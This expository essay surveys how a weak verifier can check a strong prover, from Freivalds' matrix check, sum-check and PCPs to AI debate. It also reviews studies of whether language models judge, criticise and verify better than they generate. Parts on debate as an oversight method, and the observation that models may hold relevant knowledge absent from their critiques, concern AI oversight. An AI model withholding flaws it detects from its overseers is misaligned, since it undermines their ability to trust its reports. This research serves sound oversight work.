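Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, had already proposed a method in which the critic need not locate the flaw. The critic estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and the maker has to show that one of the estimates is wrong. If neither can locate a flaw, the critic wins. Their guarantee that an honest maker can win also requires an argument that small changes in these probabilities do not overturn. (A version from July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined this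 requirement wrongly.)

Both methods reject some correct arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their method cannot tell true delicate arguments from false ones. The loss is easiest to accept when people judge each step by eye, because someone who is right about each step 99% of the time, with independent mistakes, judges all 100 steps of an argument correctly only 37% of the time. A mathematical proof can also fail because of one bad step, but if its author writes it in a formal language, a computer can check every step.

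## How a weak verifier can check a strong prover

A verifier can sometimes catch an error anywhere in a long calculation by running one random check on the result, without repeating the calculation. In 1977, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple example, which tests whether two matrices (grids of numbers) were multiplied correctly.

### Checking a matrix product with coin flips

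Multiplying a matrix by a column of numbers gives a new column. Each entry in the new column comes from multiplying the entries of one row of the matrix by the corresponding numbers in the original column and adding the results. The product AB of two matrices is the matrix that has the same effect on every column as multiplying the column by B and then by A.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and someone claims that AB is the matrix C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last entry should be 50. The verifier, who doesn't know this, flips a coin twice to get a random column r of 0s and 1s. She computes Br, then A(Br), and compares that with Cr.

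If r is (0, 1), then Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), but Cr is (22, 51), so C is wrong. If r is (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), and the check misses the error because the second column of C, which contains it, is multiplied by 0. Two of the four possible choices of r expose the error.

A wrong product of any size passes a round with probability at most 1/2. Suppose C has a wrong entry in column j, and the verifier has flipped every coin except the one for that column. In the row of the wrong entry, changing the last coin from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides, so the difference can't be zero for both values, and at least one of them reveals the error. The probability that a wrong product passes twenty independent rounds is at most 1 in 1,048,576.

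Multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices by the school method takes a trillion multiplications. Each round of the check takes at most 300 million, so 20 rounds take less than 1% of the work. Faster methods exist, but Thaler notes in the textbook *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2023) that the fastest known is impractical and still takes about n^2.37 steps for n-by-n matrices, while the check takes a small multiple of n².

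The verifier must flip the coins that determine r after she receives C. If the maker knew that r would be (1, 0), he could put anything in the second column of C.

### Proving that two things differ

Freivalds' verifier doesn't need to ask the maker anything. In an interactive proof, a verifier who runs in polynomial time and can flip coins exchanges messages with a prover, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. Thaler gives two requirements:

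- Completeness: if the claim is true, a prover who follows the procedure convinces the verifier with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover convinces her with probability above 1/3, whatever its strategy and however much computing power it has.

The thresholds are conventional, since repeating the protocol can make both errors tiny. Soundness limits the false positive rate for each false claim, whereas the rates in the earlier table were averages over a batch. A dishonest prover therefore cannot exceed this limit by searching for false claims that the verifier is especially bad at judging.

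*Zero Knowledge Proofs*, a set of lecture slides by Rosu, describes a verifier who owns two objects of different colours but cannot tell them apart. A prover who sees the colours can still convince her that they differ. She puts the objects behind her back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. A prover who sees a difference can always answer correctly. If the objects were identical, he could only guess, and would get 20 answers in a row right about once in a million attempts.

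The same trick works for two graphs that a prover claims are not isomorphic:

1. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs by flipping a coin.
2. She relabels its points at random and sends the prover the result.
3. The prover has to name the graph she started from.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the relabelled graph matches only one of them, and a powerful enough prover can work out which. If they are isomorphic, a random relabelling of one looks exactly like a random relabelling of the other, so no amount of computing power can tell the prover which graph was used. The verifier can therefore confirm a universal claim, that no relabelling turns one graph into the other, even though nobody knows a type of short certificate that works for every non-isomorphic pair.

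The verifier has to keep the result of her coin flip secret until the prover answers. Thaler points out that interaction adds nothing if she doesn't use randomness, because the prover could then predict all her questions and hand over the whole conversation in advance, as an ordinary certificate.

### Confirming how many solutions a formula has

A claim that a formula has exactly 4,812 solutions also has no known short certificate, but it has an interactive proof. This proof, the sum-check protocol of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, starts by turning the formula into a polynomial.

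Take the formula "x is true, or y is false", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The polynomial g(x, y) = 1 − y + xy equals 1 for each of the three solutions and 0 for the remaining assignment, so the number of solutions is the sum of g over all four assignments. An honest prover and a verifier proceed like this:

1. The prover claims that the sum is 3. He adds up g over the two values of y only, leaving x open, and sends the result, 1 + x.
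2. The verifier checks that the values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 2, add up to 3. She then picks a random number for x, say 5, where 1 + x equals 6.
3. The prover now has to justify the 6. He sends g(5, y), which is 1 + 4y.
4. The verifier checks that the values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 1 and 5, add up to 6. She picks a random number for y, say 7, where 1 + 4y equals 29. Finally she works out g(5, 7) herself, gets 29, and accepts.

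A prover who claims four solutions can't send 1 + x, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. If he sends 1 + 2x instead, he passes the first check. But at x = 5 this equals 11 instead of 6, so he has a new false claim to defend. He might then send 3 + 5y, whose values at 0 and 1 do add up to 11. At y = 7 that gives 38, but the verifier calculates 29.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so in each round at most one number would let a cheating prover go undetected. If the verifier picks at random from 101 numbers, and both sides keep only remainders after division by 101, the verifier accepts a false count with probability at most 2/101.

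Larger formulas give curves that can cross more often, but the verifier can pick from far more numbers. A formula with 50 variables and 200 conditions takes 50 rounds. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a 19-digit prime, the chance of accepting a false count is at most one in 100 trillion by Thaler's general bound. The verifier evaluates the polynomial at one point, while the honest prover has to add up about 10¹⁵ terms, roughly the same work as a brute-force count without any proof.

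Adi Shamir extended the method to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. PSPACE includes NP and coNP, and most theorists believe it is much larger than either.

A verifier can check still more problems with a second prover, if the two provers can't communicate once the questions begin. Thaler compares them to suspects whom the police question in separate rooms. A single prover can fit each answer to everything the verifier has asked so far, but a second prover who hears only one of those questions can't know which answer would fit. With separated provers, a polynomial-time verifier can check every problem in NEXP, which is defined like NP except that the certificate may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.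 This result is known as MIP = NEXP.

### Rewriting a proof so that errors spread

A verifier can also check a single written proof very quickly if its author puts it in a special format. The format relies on codes that magnify small differences. Thaler illustrates one with the lists (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0), which differ in one place out of three. The code treats them as the polynomials 2 + x + x² and 2 + x, and lists the remainder when each polynomial's value is divided by 11, for every whole number x from 0 to 10. The two new lists differ in ten places out of eleven, so a verifier who compares them at one random place will notice the difference 91% of the time.

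A probabilistically checkable proof combines such codes with tests for whether the encoded text is a valid proof. The tests must also catch text that isn't a correct encoding of anything. The PCP theorem, from the 1990s, shows that any proof of a statement in NP can be written so that the verifier reads only a constant number of places, however long the proof is. If the statement is false, a fixed share of the possible tests will fail whatever the prover writes, and repeating the test can make the chance of a mistake as small as needed. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) states that three randomly chosen bits are enough for a meaningful check.

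Reading random lines of an ordinary document gives no such assurance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention companies and governments that have lost millions through misplaced commas in contracts and laws. Like a long argument with one false step, a contract can fail because of a single line, and a reader who samples a few lines will probably miss it. An encoding would spread the error only if the prover could first state exactly the claim that the contract is sound and the evidence for it.

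### Delegated computation

Suppose a weak device, such as a phone, asks an untrusted server to run a program and wants proof that the output is correct. Early interactive proofs were no use for this, because the honest prover needed more than polynomial time even when the original task was easy. For a broad class of computations, *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017, the full version of a 2008 paper) gave the first interactive proofs in which the honest prover's work is polynomial in the size of the computation and the verifier does far less work than running the computation would take.

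Their method treats a computation as layers of simple operations. The sum-check protocol reduces the prover's claim about the output to a claim about the layer before it, and repeating this leads back to a claim about the input, which the verifier can check herself. Her work grows with the number of layers and the length of the input, but hardly at all with the total number of operations. Adding a million numbers takes almost a million additions but only 20 layers, because a computer can add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, until one is left. If every operation needs the result of the one before, there are as many layers as operations, and the method saves her no work.

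A polynomial-time prover can still be too slow to use. Thaler recalls that naive implementations of the general theory would have taken the prover trillions of years even for very short computations. Researchers had greatly reduced this overhead by 2023, but producing a proof still took a good deal more computation than running the program.

Goldwasser and colleagues also explain why putting a probabilistically checkable proof on a server isn't enough. The verifier must either hold the whole proof or know that the prover can't change it after she starts asking questions. Cryptography can commit the prover to a fixed text, but then soundness holds only against provers who can't break the cryptography.

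### An essay, a business plan and a program

These methods need a claim exact enough for a computer to evaluate, random questions that the prover can't predict, and a way to make one error affect many of the possible checks. Either the prover's encoding or the verifier's question can spread the error. For instance, multiplying C by Freivalds' random column mixes all the columns of C.

Someone checking an essay can usually rely only on unpredictable questions, because nobody has an exact definition of a sound argument in prose to encode. For example, an editor can wait for the finished text and then look up some of its citations at random. She is likely to catch a writer who invented many of them, but not one who invented only the citation on which the whole argument rests.

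A delegated-computation proof could confirm that a business plan's projected profit follows from its assumptions, even if the projection came from an enormous simulation. It could not confirm the assumption that 10,000 customers will sign up, because no calculation can establish that. An investor can ask the founder unexpected questions about the assumption, but good answers only show that the founder has thought about customers.

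Whether a weak verifier can check a claim about a program depends on the claim. "This program outputs 17 on this input" meets every condition. "This program meets its specification on every input" is exact if the specification is in a formal language, and anyone who has a formal proof could encode it for quick checking. Without a proof, the verifier can run random tests, but these can miss a rare failure. "This program does what the customer wanted" is no more exact than a claim about an essay.

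Sometimes the verifier can check the program's outputs instead of its code. If the program multiplies matrices, she can run Freivalds' check on each product as it arrives. She will almost always catch a wrong product, even if someone has hidden a back door in the code.

### When people's judgments are steps in the calculation

A contract's soundness could be defined exactly, for instance by calling a contract sound if an expert would approve every clause. The calculation would then consult the expert as a black box, which returns answers without revealing how it reached them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem no longer hold in general for such calculations. In the sum-check protocol, for example, the verifier can set x to 5, although x stands for true or false, because she has the formula. An expert can say whether a clause is acceptable, but there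 is no formula for the expert's judgment to put 5 into.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that one prover can still be enough if changing any small share of the judgments would leave the conclusion the same. If the conclusion withstands changes to any 5% of them, their most efficient method requires the verifier to obtain only a fixed multiple of 20 judgments herself, however many the whole calculation uses. No such method works for every calculation, because when the conclusion depends on every judgment, she has to check them all.

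Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority view, may make many tasks robust. But it doesn't solve the problem for their own leading example, a long legal contract. Suppose five experts judge each of 1,000 clauses, and the contract passes only if a majority approves every clause. A prover can hide one bad clause by misreporting at most three of the 5,000 answers. The conclusion is guaranteed to survive only two arbitrary changes, so the verifier would need some multiple of 2,500 judgments, which is more than one per clause.

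Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, uses a second prover as an opponent of the first. The theory still works when human judgments are a black box. A debater who claims a result after a million steps of reasoning states where the reasoning stood halfway. His opponent picks the half that she says contains a mistake, and he states where the reasoning stood at the midpoint of that half. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which a person judges.

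The 2018 theory allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side can win with work proportional to T log T, where T is the number of steps in the reasoning, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant as T grows. Their theorem assumes that a person with enough time could check all of the reasoning, and that the debaters can accurately predict human judgments. Obfuscated arguments remain a problem when a person couldn't check all of the reasoning even with enough time.

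The theorem also describes a winning strategy for the honest side, but it does not show that training would lead an AI to adopt it. Chen and colleagues doubt that real debaters will be equally able and that one of them will be truthful.

Human judgments also vary, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend their result to experts who answer partly at random. The number of judgments needed then grows with K², where K measures how strongly small shifts in the experts' answers can change the final conclusion. If K stays constant as the reasoning gets longer, the number of judgments also stays constant. In the worst case, K grows in proportion to the number of steps, and asking a person about every step would require fewer judgments.

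## Recognizing and producing in people and in language models

We have to measure how much easier it is for people to judge an answer than to produce one, because no theorem establishes it. Psychologists have studied this gap most thoroughly in memory. After studying a list of words, people can usually pick out more of them from a longer list than they can write down on a blank page.

One explanation, the generate-and-recognize account, treats recall as two steps. Someone trying to remember a list of words first thinks of candidates, then checks whether each was on the list. A recognition test supplies the candidates, so the person only has to check them. On this account, the person is both generator and verifier during recall, and recall fails if either step fails.

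Dual-process accounts instead distinguish familiarity, a feeling of having met something recently, from recollection, which brings back details of the occasion (Ozubko, Sirianni and colleagues, 2021, *Recallable but not recognizable*). People can use either to recognize a word in front of them as one from the list. But familiarity can't supply a word that isn't in front of them, so psychologists usually assume that recall requires recollection.

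On both accounts, recognition takes less effort than recall because the test supplies the words, so people don't have to search memory for them. A memory trace too faint for recall may also be enough for recognition. But recognition still depends on memory, so someone who never saw the list can't judge which words were on it.

### Words that people recalled but did not recognize

Both accounts suggest that people should recognize any word they can recall. In 1973, the psychologists Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson found that they often don't. *Encoding specificity revisited* (2012), which reuses their design, describes four phases:

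1. Participants studied pairs such as "whisky–WATER". They had to learn the word in capitals, and the instructions mentioned that its partner might help them later.
2. They saw a new word with a strong link to the capitalized one, such as "lake", and wrote down six words that it brought to mind. One of the six was often "water".
3. They looked through the words they had written and circled any that they remembered studying in capitals.
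4. They saw "whisky" again and tried to recall the word that went with it.

Participants recognized only 24% of the studied words that they had just written down themselves. Given the original partners, they recalled 63%.

Tulving and Thomson concluded that a cue works only if it matches what the person stored. Someone who has stored water as something to drink with whisky may not connect it with the water in a lake. For each of the words COLD, LIGHT, HIGH, SHORT and WATER, between 13 and 21 participants wrote the word down, but none of them recognized it. Participants did recognize QUEEN and BUG more than half the time. Names that bring only one person to mind, such as Kierkegaard, almost never produce this failure, which also suggests that it depends on words having several meanings.

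"Whisky" helped participants recall the word, while "lake" made them less likely to think of the meaning they had studied. The experiment shows that a change of context can outweigh the usual advantage of recognition, so the two percentages don't show that recall is easier in general.

Ozubko and colleagues found a milder version of the effect with no delay between the two tests. Students studied 24 words. Then, on each of 48 trials, they typed a word, from the list if they could, and immediately marked it as old or new. They mistakenly marked as new 22% of the studied words they produced with a cue and 7% of those they produced without one. A cue like "left" can bring "right" to mind by association alone, so a student may produce a studied word without remembering that it was on the list.

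### Judging and the skill of doing

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued that judging often takes the same skill as doing. People who don't know a rule of grammar will break it and won't notice that they have. In their experiments, people who scored lowest on tests of grammar, logic and humour greatly overestimated how they compared with others.

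Statisticians have objected that much of this pattern would appear even if skill had no effect on how well people judge themselves. If everyone guessed that they were at the 60th percentile, the lowest-scoring quarter, who average between the 12th and 13th percentiles, would overestimate by nearly 50 points, and the highest-scoring quarter would underestimate by nearly 30. Luck adds to the effect because some people score in the lowest quarter on a bad day but base their guesses on how they usually do.

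This objection is weaker against another part of the study, in which participants graded other people's grammar tests and the weakest scorers graded less accurately. But taking the test meant deciding whether a phrase was correct and, if not, choosing a replacement. This was already a form of judging, so it is unsurprising that the two skills went together. The finding counts against the idea that judging grammar takes less skill than getting it right, but we can infer little from it about whether someone who could never write a novel can recognize a good one.

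The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argue that people can learn to judge a field without being able to contribute to it. They call this interactional expertise, and people acquire it by talking at length with specialists. Collins spent decades among physicists who look for gravitational waves. When he and a physicist answered the same technical questions, other physicists who read the answers could not reliably tell which were his.

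This supports the idea that judging can take less skill than producing, since Collins could not have run the experiments he discussed. It doesn't show that judging takes less time and effort, because he needed years of immersion, which few customers of a doctor or a mechanic could match. He also still needed knowledge, and depended on the physicists for it. The test measured whether he could talk like a specialist, not how often he could tell a correct result from a mistaken one.

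### The Generative AI Paradox

People who can write an expert summary of an article can almost always answer simple questions about it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), a study from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, proposed that this inference fails for AI models. Let g be a measure of how well someone produces answers on a task t, and u a measure of how well they understand such answers. The hypothesis is that

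if g(person, t) = g(model, t), then u(person, t) − u(model, t) > ε,

where ε is a reasonably large margin. In words, a person who produces answers as well as the model does will understand them considerably better.

The researchers measured understanding with two tests. In the selective test, the model had to pick the right answer from several candidates. In the interrogative test, it had to answer questions about something a model had generated.

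For language, they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of tasks, including dialogue, summarization and common-sense questions. Crowd workers judged whether the models' free answers and answers written by people were acceptable. Workers also took the selective test. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one model produced acceptable answers more often than people but chose among candidates less accurately. On seven sets, both models did.

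In the interrogative test, the models often gave wrong answers about passages they had written, and people who read the same passages did better. The researchers did not test people on their own writing but assumed they would be nearly perfect, which is plausible for simple questions. Some of their example errors are debatable. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends build a house after "years of saving money and sketching designs", and one of them, Bob, sketches the final design. GPT-4 later answered that Bob had sketched the house once. The researchers count this as wrong because of the earlier sketches, but the story doesn't specify who drew them.

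For images, Midjourney drew pictures from written prompts, and other models chose which of two pictures fitted a prompt. The results, with the best choosing model for each source of prompts, were:

| Source of prompts | Prompts for which Midjourney drew a fitting image | Best model's correct choices | People's correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 85% | 88% | 93% |
| PaintSkill (object counts and positions) | 80% | 85% | 99% |
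| T2I-CompBench (complex combinations) | 71% | 88% | 97% |
| DrawBench (long texts and rare words) | 63% | 85% | 100% |

Models also did worse than people at answering questions about Midjourney's images. On the COCO prompts, people answered 96% of the questions correctly, the best model 92.5% and Google's Bard 74%.

### Worse than one's own production, or worse than a person

People often summarize the paradox as the claim that AI models are worse at judging than at producing. The image results don't support that. In every row of the table, the best model chose correctly more often than Midjourney drew a fitting image, even though Midjourney got four attempts at each prompt. (The two columns are hard to compare directly, because guessing between two images is right half the time.)

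The table shows that models chose less accurately than people. Establishing the paradox also requires knowing how well people draw. The researchers reasonably assumed that an average person could not match Midjourney's style. But PaintSkill prompts specify things like the number and arrangement of objects, which many people could sketch correctly.

GPT-4 was also often better at judging whether its own text met exact instructions than at following them. It frequently failed at tasks with strict word positions and counts, such as writing a ten-word sentence whose third word is "soft", seventh is "beach" and tenth is "math".

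Developers who want to use a model to filter its own answers need to know how often it accepts right and wrong ones, whether or not a person would judge better. The comparison with people matters to readers who see a fluent answer and assume the model would notice a mistake in it, as they reasonably might assume of a human author.

A student who can define a concept correctly can usually apply it, which is why an exam can test understanding with only a few questions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues found that models often defined a concept correctly and then misapplied it. In one example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it recognized that the words didn't rhyme, so in this case it was better at judging a rhyme than at producing one.

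### When a second look makes answers worse

Asking models to check their work should help if they can reliably recognize their mistakes, but the evidence in 2023 was mixed. *The Generative AI Paradox* itself cites studies in which models identified invented content in their own answers and improved their work by criticizing it. But in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally became less accurate when they reviewed their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. Some earlier studies had reported gains because the researchers used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

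Accuracy can fall after review even when the model judges better than chance. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right. On review, it corrects four of the ten wrong answers but replaces nine of the 90 right ones with wrong answers, which leaves it with 85 right. At 90% accuracy, a model has to be nine times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one to break even. To fix a wrong answer, it must both recognize the error and find the right answer that it missed the first time.

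These experiments predate reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, and often check them, before answering. Developers train these models to do this, so GPT-4's failures to correct itself on request are weak evidence about reasoning models.

### Testing the explanations

*The Generative AI Paradox* suggests that models may be better at producing outputs than at understanding them because training rewards them for reproducing text and encourages understanding only where it helps them do so. They are also trained on so much text that they may reuse existing solutions where a person would have to reason.

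This explanation can't be complete, because training on text does not always favour producing over judging. With the same training, GPT-4 was better at judging whether exact requirements were met than at meeting them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, also found that models trained only on statements of invented facts learned to verify those facts before they could produce them.

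GPT-4's accuracy as a judge depends heavily on which wrong candidates the researcher offers. When the wrong summaries came from unrelated articles, GPT-4 picked the correct one every time. When they contained subtle errors, it was right only 19% of the time, while people remained consistently accurate. Its accuracy as a judge can therefore be far above or far below its accuracy as a writer. The comparison with people is more reliable, because both judged the same candidates.

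The way the researchers made the hard candidates complicates even that comparison. They changed up to two names or other details in the source text and had GPT-4 write from the altered version, so GPT-4 was choosing between a person's answer and its own prose. In a separate comparison, crowd workers also often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones, partly for their style. GPT-4 may have been choosing the better-written answer, although this didn't mislead people.

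In the more recent *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 15 English words and an exact rule, such as "contains a double letter". In the judging task, a model decided whether one word at a time fitted the rule, and in the producing task it listed all the words that fitted. The researchers scored both tasks with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if the model includes most of the right words and few wrong ones.

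| Model | Judging | Listing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, reasoning off | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning on | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning on | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Reasoning removed most of the gap, presumably because the model could go through the words one by one before writing its list. Listing words from a set of 15 takes 15 judgments in one answer, so the experiment mainly shows how much worse the model does when it makes them all at once.

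Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of format on Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model without reasoning. It scored 0.76 at judging and 0.48 at listing, and the best of three rewritten prompts raised listing to 0.57. In a separate comparison, its score rose from 0.40 to 0.53 when it marked every word in a fixed form instead of writing a list. Prompt format therefore explained only part of the gap. When the model instead wrote a short program to apply the rule, running the program gave a score of 0.999, so producing the program was easier for the model than judging the words.

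Reasoning helped less reliably when the models had to write tests for computer programs. On 80 programming problems, Chen and colleagues compared how well each model judged programs directly with how well its tests sorted the same programs. With reasoning on, the score of Claude Opus 4.8's tests rose from 0.65 to 0.86, still below its 0.96 for direct judging. The score of GPT-5.1's tests fell from 0.56 to 0.48, which could be chance. Both models used a low reasoning setting, so longer reasoning might have helped more.

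In these tests, the models mostly judged answers better than they produced them. This doesn't refute the Generative AI Paradox, because Chen and colleagues did not compare the models with people who produce answers as well as the models do.

They also found that models are much better at noticing wrongly included words than missing ones. When reviewing completed word lists, models reported a wrongly included word 30 percentage points more often if the list contained one than if the list was correct. For a missing word, the difference was only 9 points and could have been due to chance. Omissions were also the only errors that every system missed in Litvak's peer-review test. To notice that a synonym is missing from a list, a reviewer has to think of it first, so checking for omissions can require the same recall as writing the list.

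## Measured gaps between answering, judging and criticizing in language models

Comparing a model's accuracy at judging with its accuracy at answering doesn't show whether its verdicts are useful. A model that gets 90% of its answers wrong can judge them with 90% accuracy by rejecting them all, but those verdicts can't help anyone choose an answer. Researchers therefore often measure how much a verifier's choices improve the answers. They use two measures, and a large value is good on one but bad on the other.

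Two papers use the term "generation-verification gap" for different measures. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the filtering gain, which is accuracy after a verifier has filtered the answers minus accuracy before. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) combines several verifiers to reduce the selection shortfall, which is how often a right answer is among the samples minus how often the verifier picks one.

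Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right on a single attempt. It then answers each question 100 times, and a verifier picks one of the answers. The pick is right for 55% of the questions, and at least one of the 100 answers is right for 90% of them (pass@100). The filtering gain is 55 − 40 = 15 points, and the selection shortfall is 90 − 55 = 35 points. A verifier that picked a right answer for 70% of the questions would raise the gain to 30 points and cut the shortfall to 20.

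The shortfall also depends on the number of samples. If 1,000 attempts raised the share of questions with at least one right answer to 95%, while the verifier's picks stayed as good as before, the shortfall would grow to 40 points even though neither the generator nor the verifier had become worse. Lucky guesses also raise that share. Someone who answers a four-option question at random has a 94% chance of choosing the right option at least once in ten attempts. A verifier could close a shortfall that comes from guessing only by answering the questions itself.

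### The formula for the filtering gain

Call the generator f and the verifier g, and let J(f) be the average quality of f's answers, which is simply its accuracy when every answer is either right or wrong. The verifier scores each answer, and a function w turns the score into a weight. Song and colleagues define the gap as

gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f),

where f[w] is the generator after its probability of giving each answer has been multiplied by that answer's weight and rescaled to add up to 1. If accepted answers get a weight of 1 and rejected ones a weight of 0, J(f[w]) is the accuracy of the accepted answers. The verifier in the first section, which raised the share of right answers from 40% to 75%, has a gap of 35 points.

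A generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, however good the verifier is. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap. For each question, they divide the gain by the room for improvement,

(accuracy after filtering − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before),

and then average over the questions. A rise from 40% to 55% on one question gives 15/60, or 25%.

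The relative gap removes the ceiling, but it rises with the generator's accuracy even when the verifier's error rates stay the same. The first section's verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. On a question that the generator gets right 10% of the time, filtering with this verifier closes 26% of the room for improvement. That share rises to 58% when the generator is right 40% of the time, and to 76% when it is right 90% of the time. A growing relative gap therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has become a better judge.

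### Telling that an answer is bad and explaining why

The 2022 OpenAI experiments on critiques of summaries included an early attempt to compare answering, judging and criticizing. Saunders and colleagues trained the same models on all three tasks, so that the critic would know whatever the writer knew. They then put the three abilities on one scale, the quality of the answers that result:

- Generation: the average quality of a single answer.
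- Discrimination: the quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to have a flaw.
- Critique: the quality when the model writes two answers, criticizes both, and keeps the one with the less serious flaw. People decide whether each criticism is valid and how serious it is.

Besides the summaries, the researchers used four synthetic tasks, in which a program took the place of the people. These included adding six-digit numbers, solving satisfiability formulas, and answering multiple-choice questions about a passage. The differences came out as follows:

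| Difference | Result |
|---|---|
| Discrimination minus generation | Positive, except where a model could not do the task at all |
| Critique minus generation | Positive, with the same exception |
| Discrimination minus critique | Positive for summaries and satisfiability, negative for addition and reading questions |

A positive difference in the last row suggests that a model can tell an answer is bad without being able to explain why. This is a problem for Christiano's plan of having AI systems point out flaws for people to confirm, because people never hear about a flaw that the model detects but can't describe.

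The negative differences may arise because a model can suggest uncertain flaws when it criticizes an answer, and the person or program checking the criticism will discard the wrong ones. There is no such check when the model only rates the answers.

Saunders and colleagues compared five models of increasing capability. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticize. But for summaries, discrimination exceeded critique by about the same amount at every size, and on the synthetic tasks the gap showed no consistent trend. The researchers concluded that larger models might still have relevant knowledge that was missing from their critiques.

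Models may judge better than they criticize partly because they can rate a summary correctly without noticing its flaws. Saunders and colleagues note that a model might recognize a labeler's writing style and guess that this labeler's summaries tend to have flaws. Labelers also provided the quality ratings for summaries, and they miss flaws themselves.

### Larger models and stronger verifiers

Song and colleagues studied base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged each answer once. The main tests were GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and the harder MATH benchmark.

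Under some methods of judging, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in a model's original training. The trend was clearest when the model was asked to give reasons and then a score from 1 to 10. Song and colleagues conjecture that, within a family of models, every tenfold increase in this computation adds about the same amount to the relative gap. They found no similar trend in the absolute gap. Larger models are also more accurate, which by itself raises the relative gap, so the trend is only weak evidence that they judge better.

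The measured gain also depends a good deal on how researchers get the model's verdict. For a Qwen-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the gain was 5.3 points when they used the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", but 1.3 points when they had the model reason before giving a yes-or-no verdict.

When a model checks its own answers, making it larger changes both the generator and the verifier. To separate the effects, Song and colleagues paired generators and verifiers of different sizes. A stronger verifier increased the gain from checking a given generator's answers, while a stronger generator reduced the gain from using a given verifier. They attribute the reduction to stronger generators' errors being harder to detect. Because the two effects oppose each other when a model checks itself, a larger model doesn't necessarily gain more from self-checking.

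The results for Sudoku show that an easy check helps only a verifier that can carry it out. The researchers used 288 puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid, which has only 12 rows, columns and boxes to check. Most models still gained nothing:

| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy before filtering | Filtering gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 |
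| 72 billion | 8.8% | +17.0 |

Filtering nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy, to about 26%, but the smaller models gained nothing. They rarely produced a correct grid, but that alone doesn't explain it, because a verifier that accepted 90% of right grids and 20% of wrong ones would have raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 2% to about 9%. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' training text included checks of mathematical answers but not of Sudoku grids, and that the smaller models could not reason well enough to compensate.

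### Hard problems and strong generators

A filtering gain depends on both the generator's accuracy and the verifier's two kinds of error, accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones, so it doesn't show why a verifier helps or fails. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the two error rates separately in *Variation in Verification*. They used 14 open models and GPT-4o, each as both generator and verifier, on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and verbal reasoning. They defined a problem's difficulty by the 15 models' average success rate on it.

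Verifiers accepted a larger share of right answers on easier problems, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the candidate. When their own solution is wrong, they reject a right answer because it differs. On hard problems, in 39% of the cases where GPT-4o rejected a right answer, its own solution contained a mistake.

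This way of checking can do worse than flipping a coin. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always chooses a wrong one. It then rejects every right answer. When the generator is also wrong, it has chosen one of the same two wrong options, so it matches the verifier about half the time, and the verifier rejects its answer the other half. The verifier therefore judges 0% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones correctly, an average of 25%, whereas a coin would average 50%. Zhou and colleagues found averages below 50% on hard verbal reasoning questions and offer this explanation. As with yes-or-no questions, the problem arises because there are so few possible answers.

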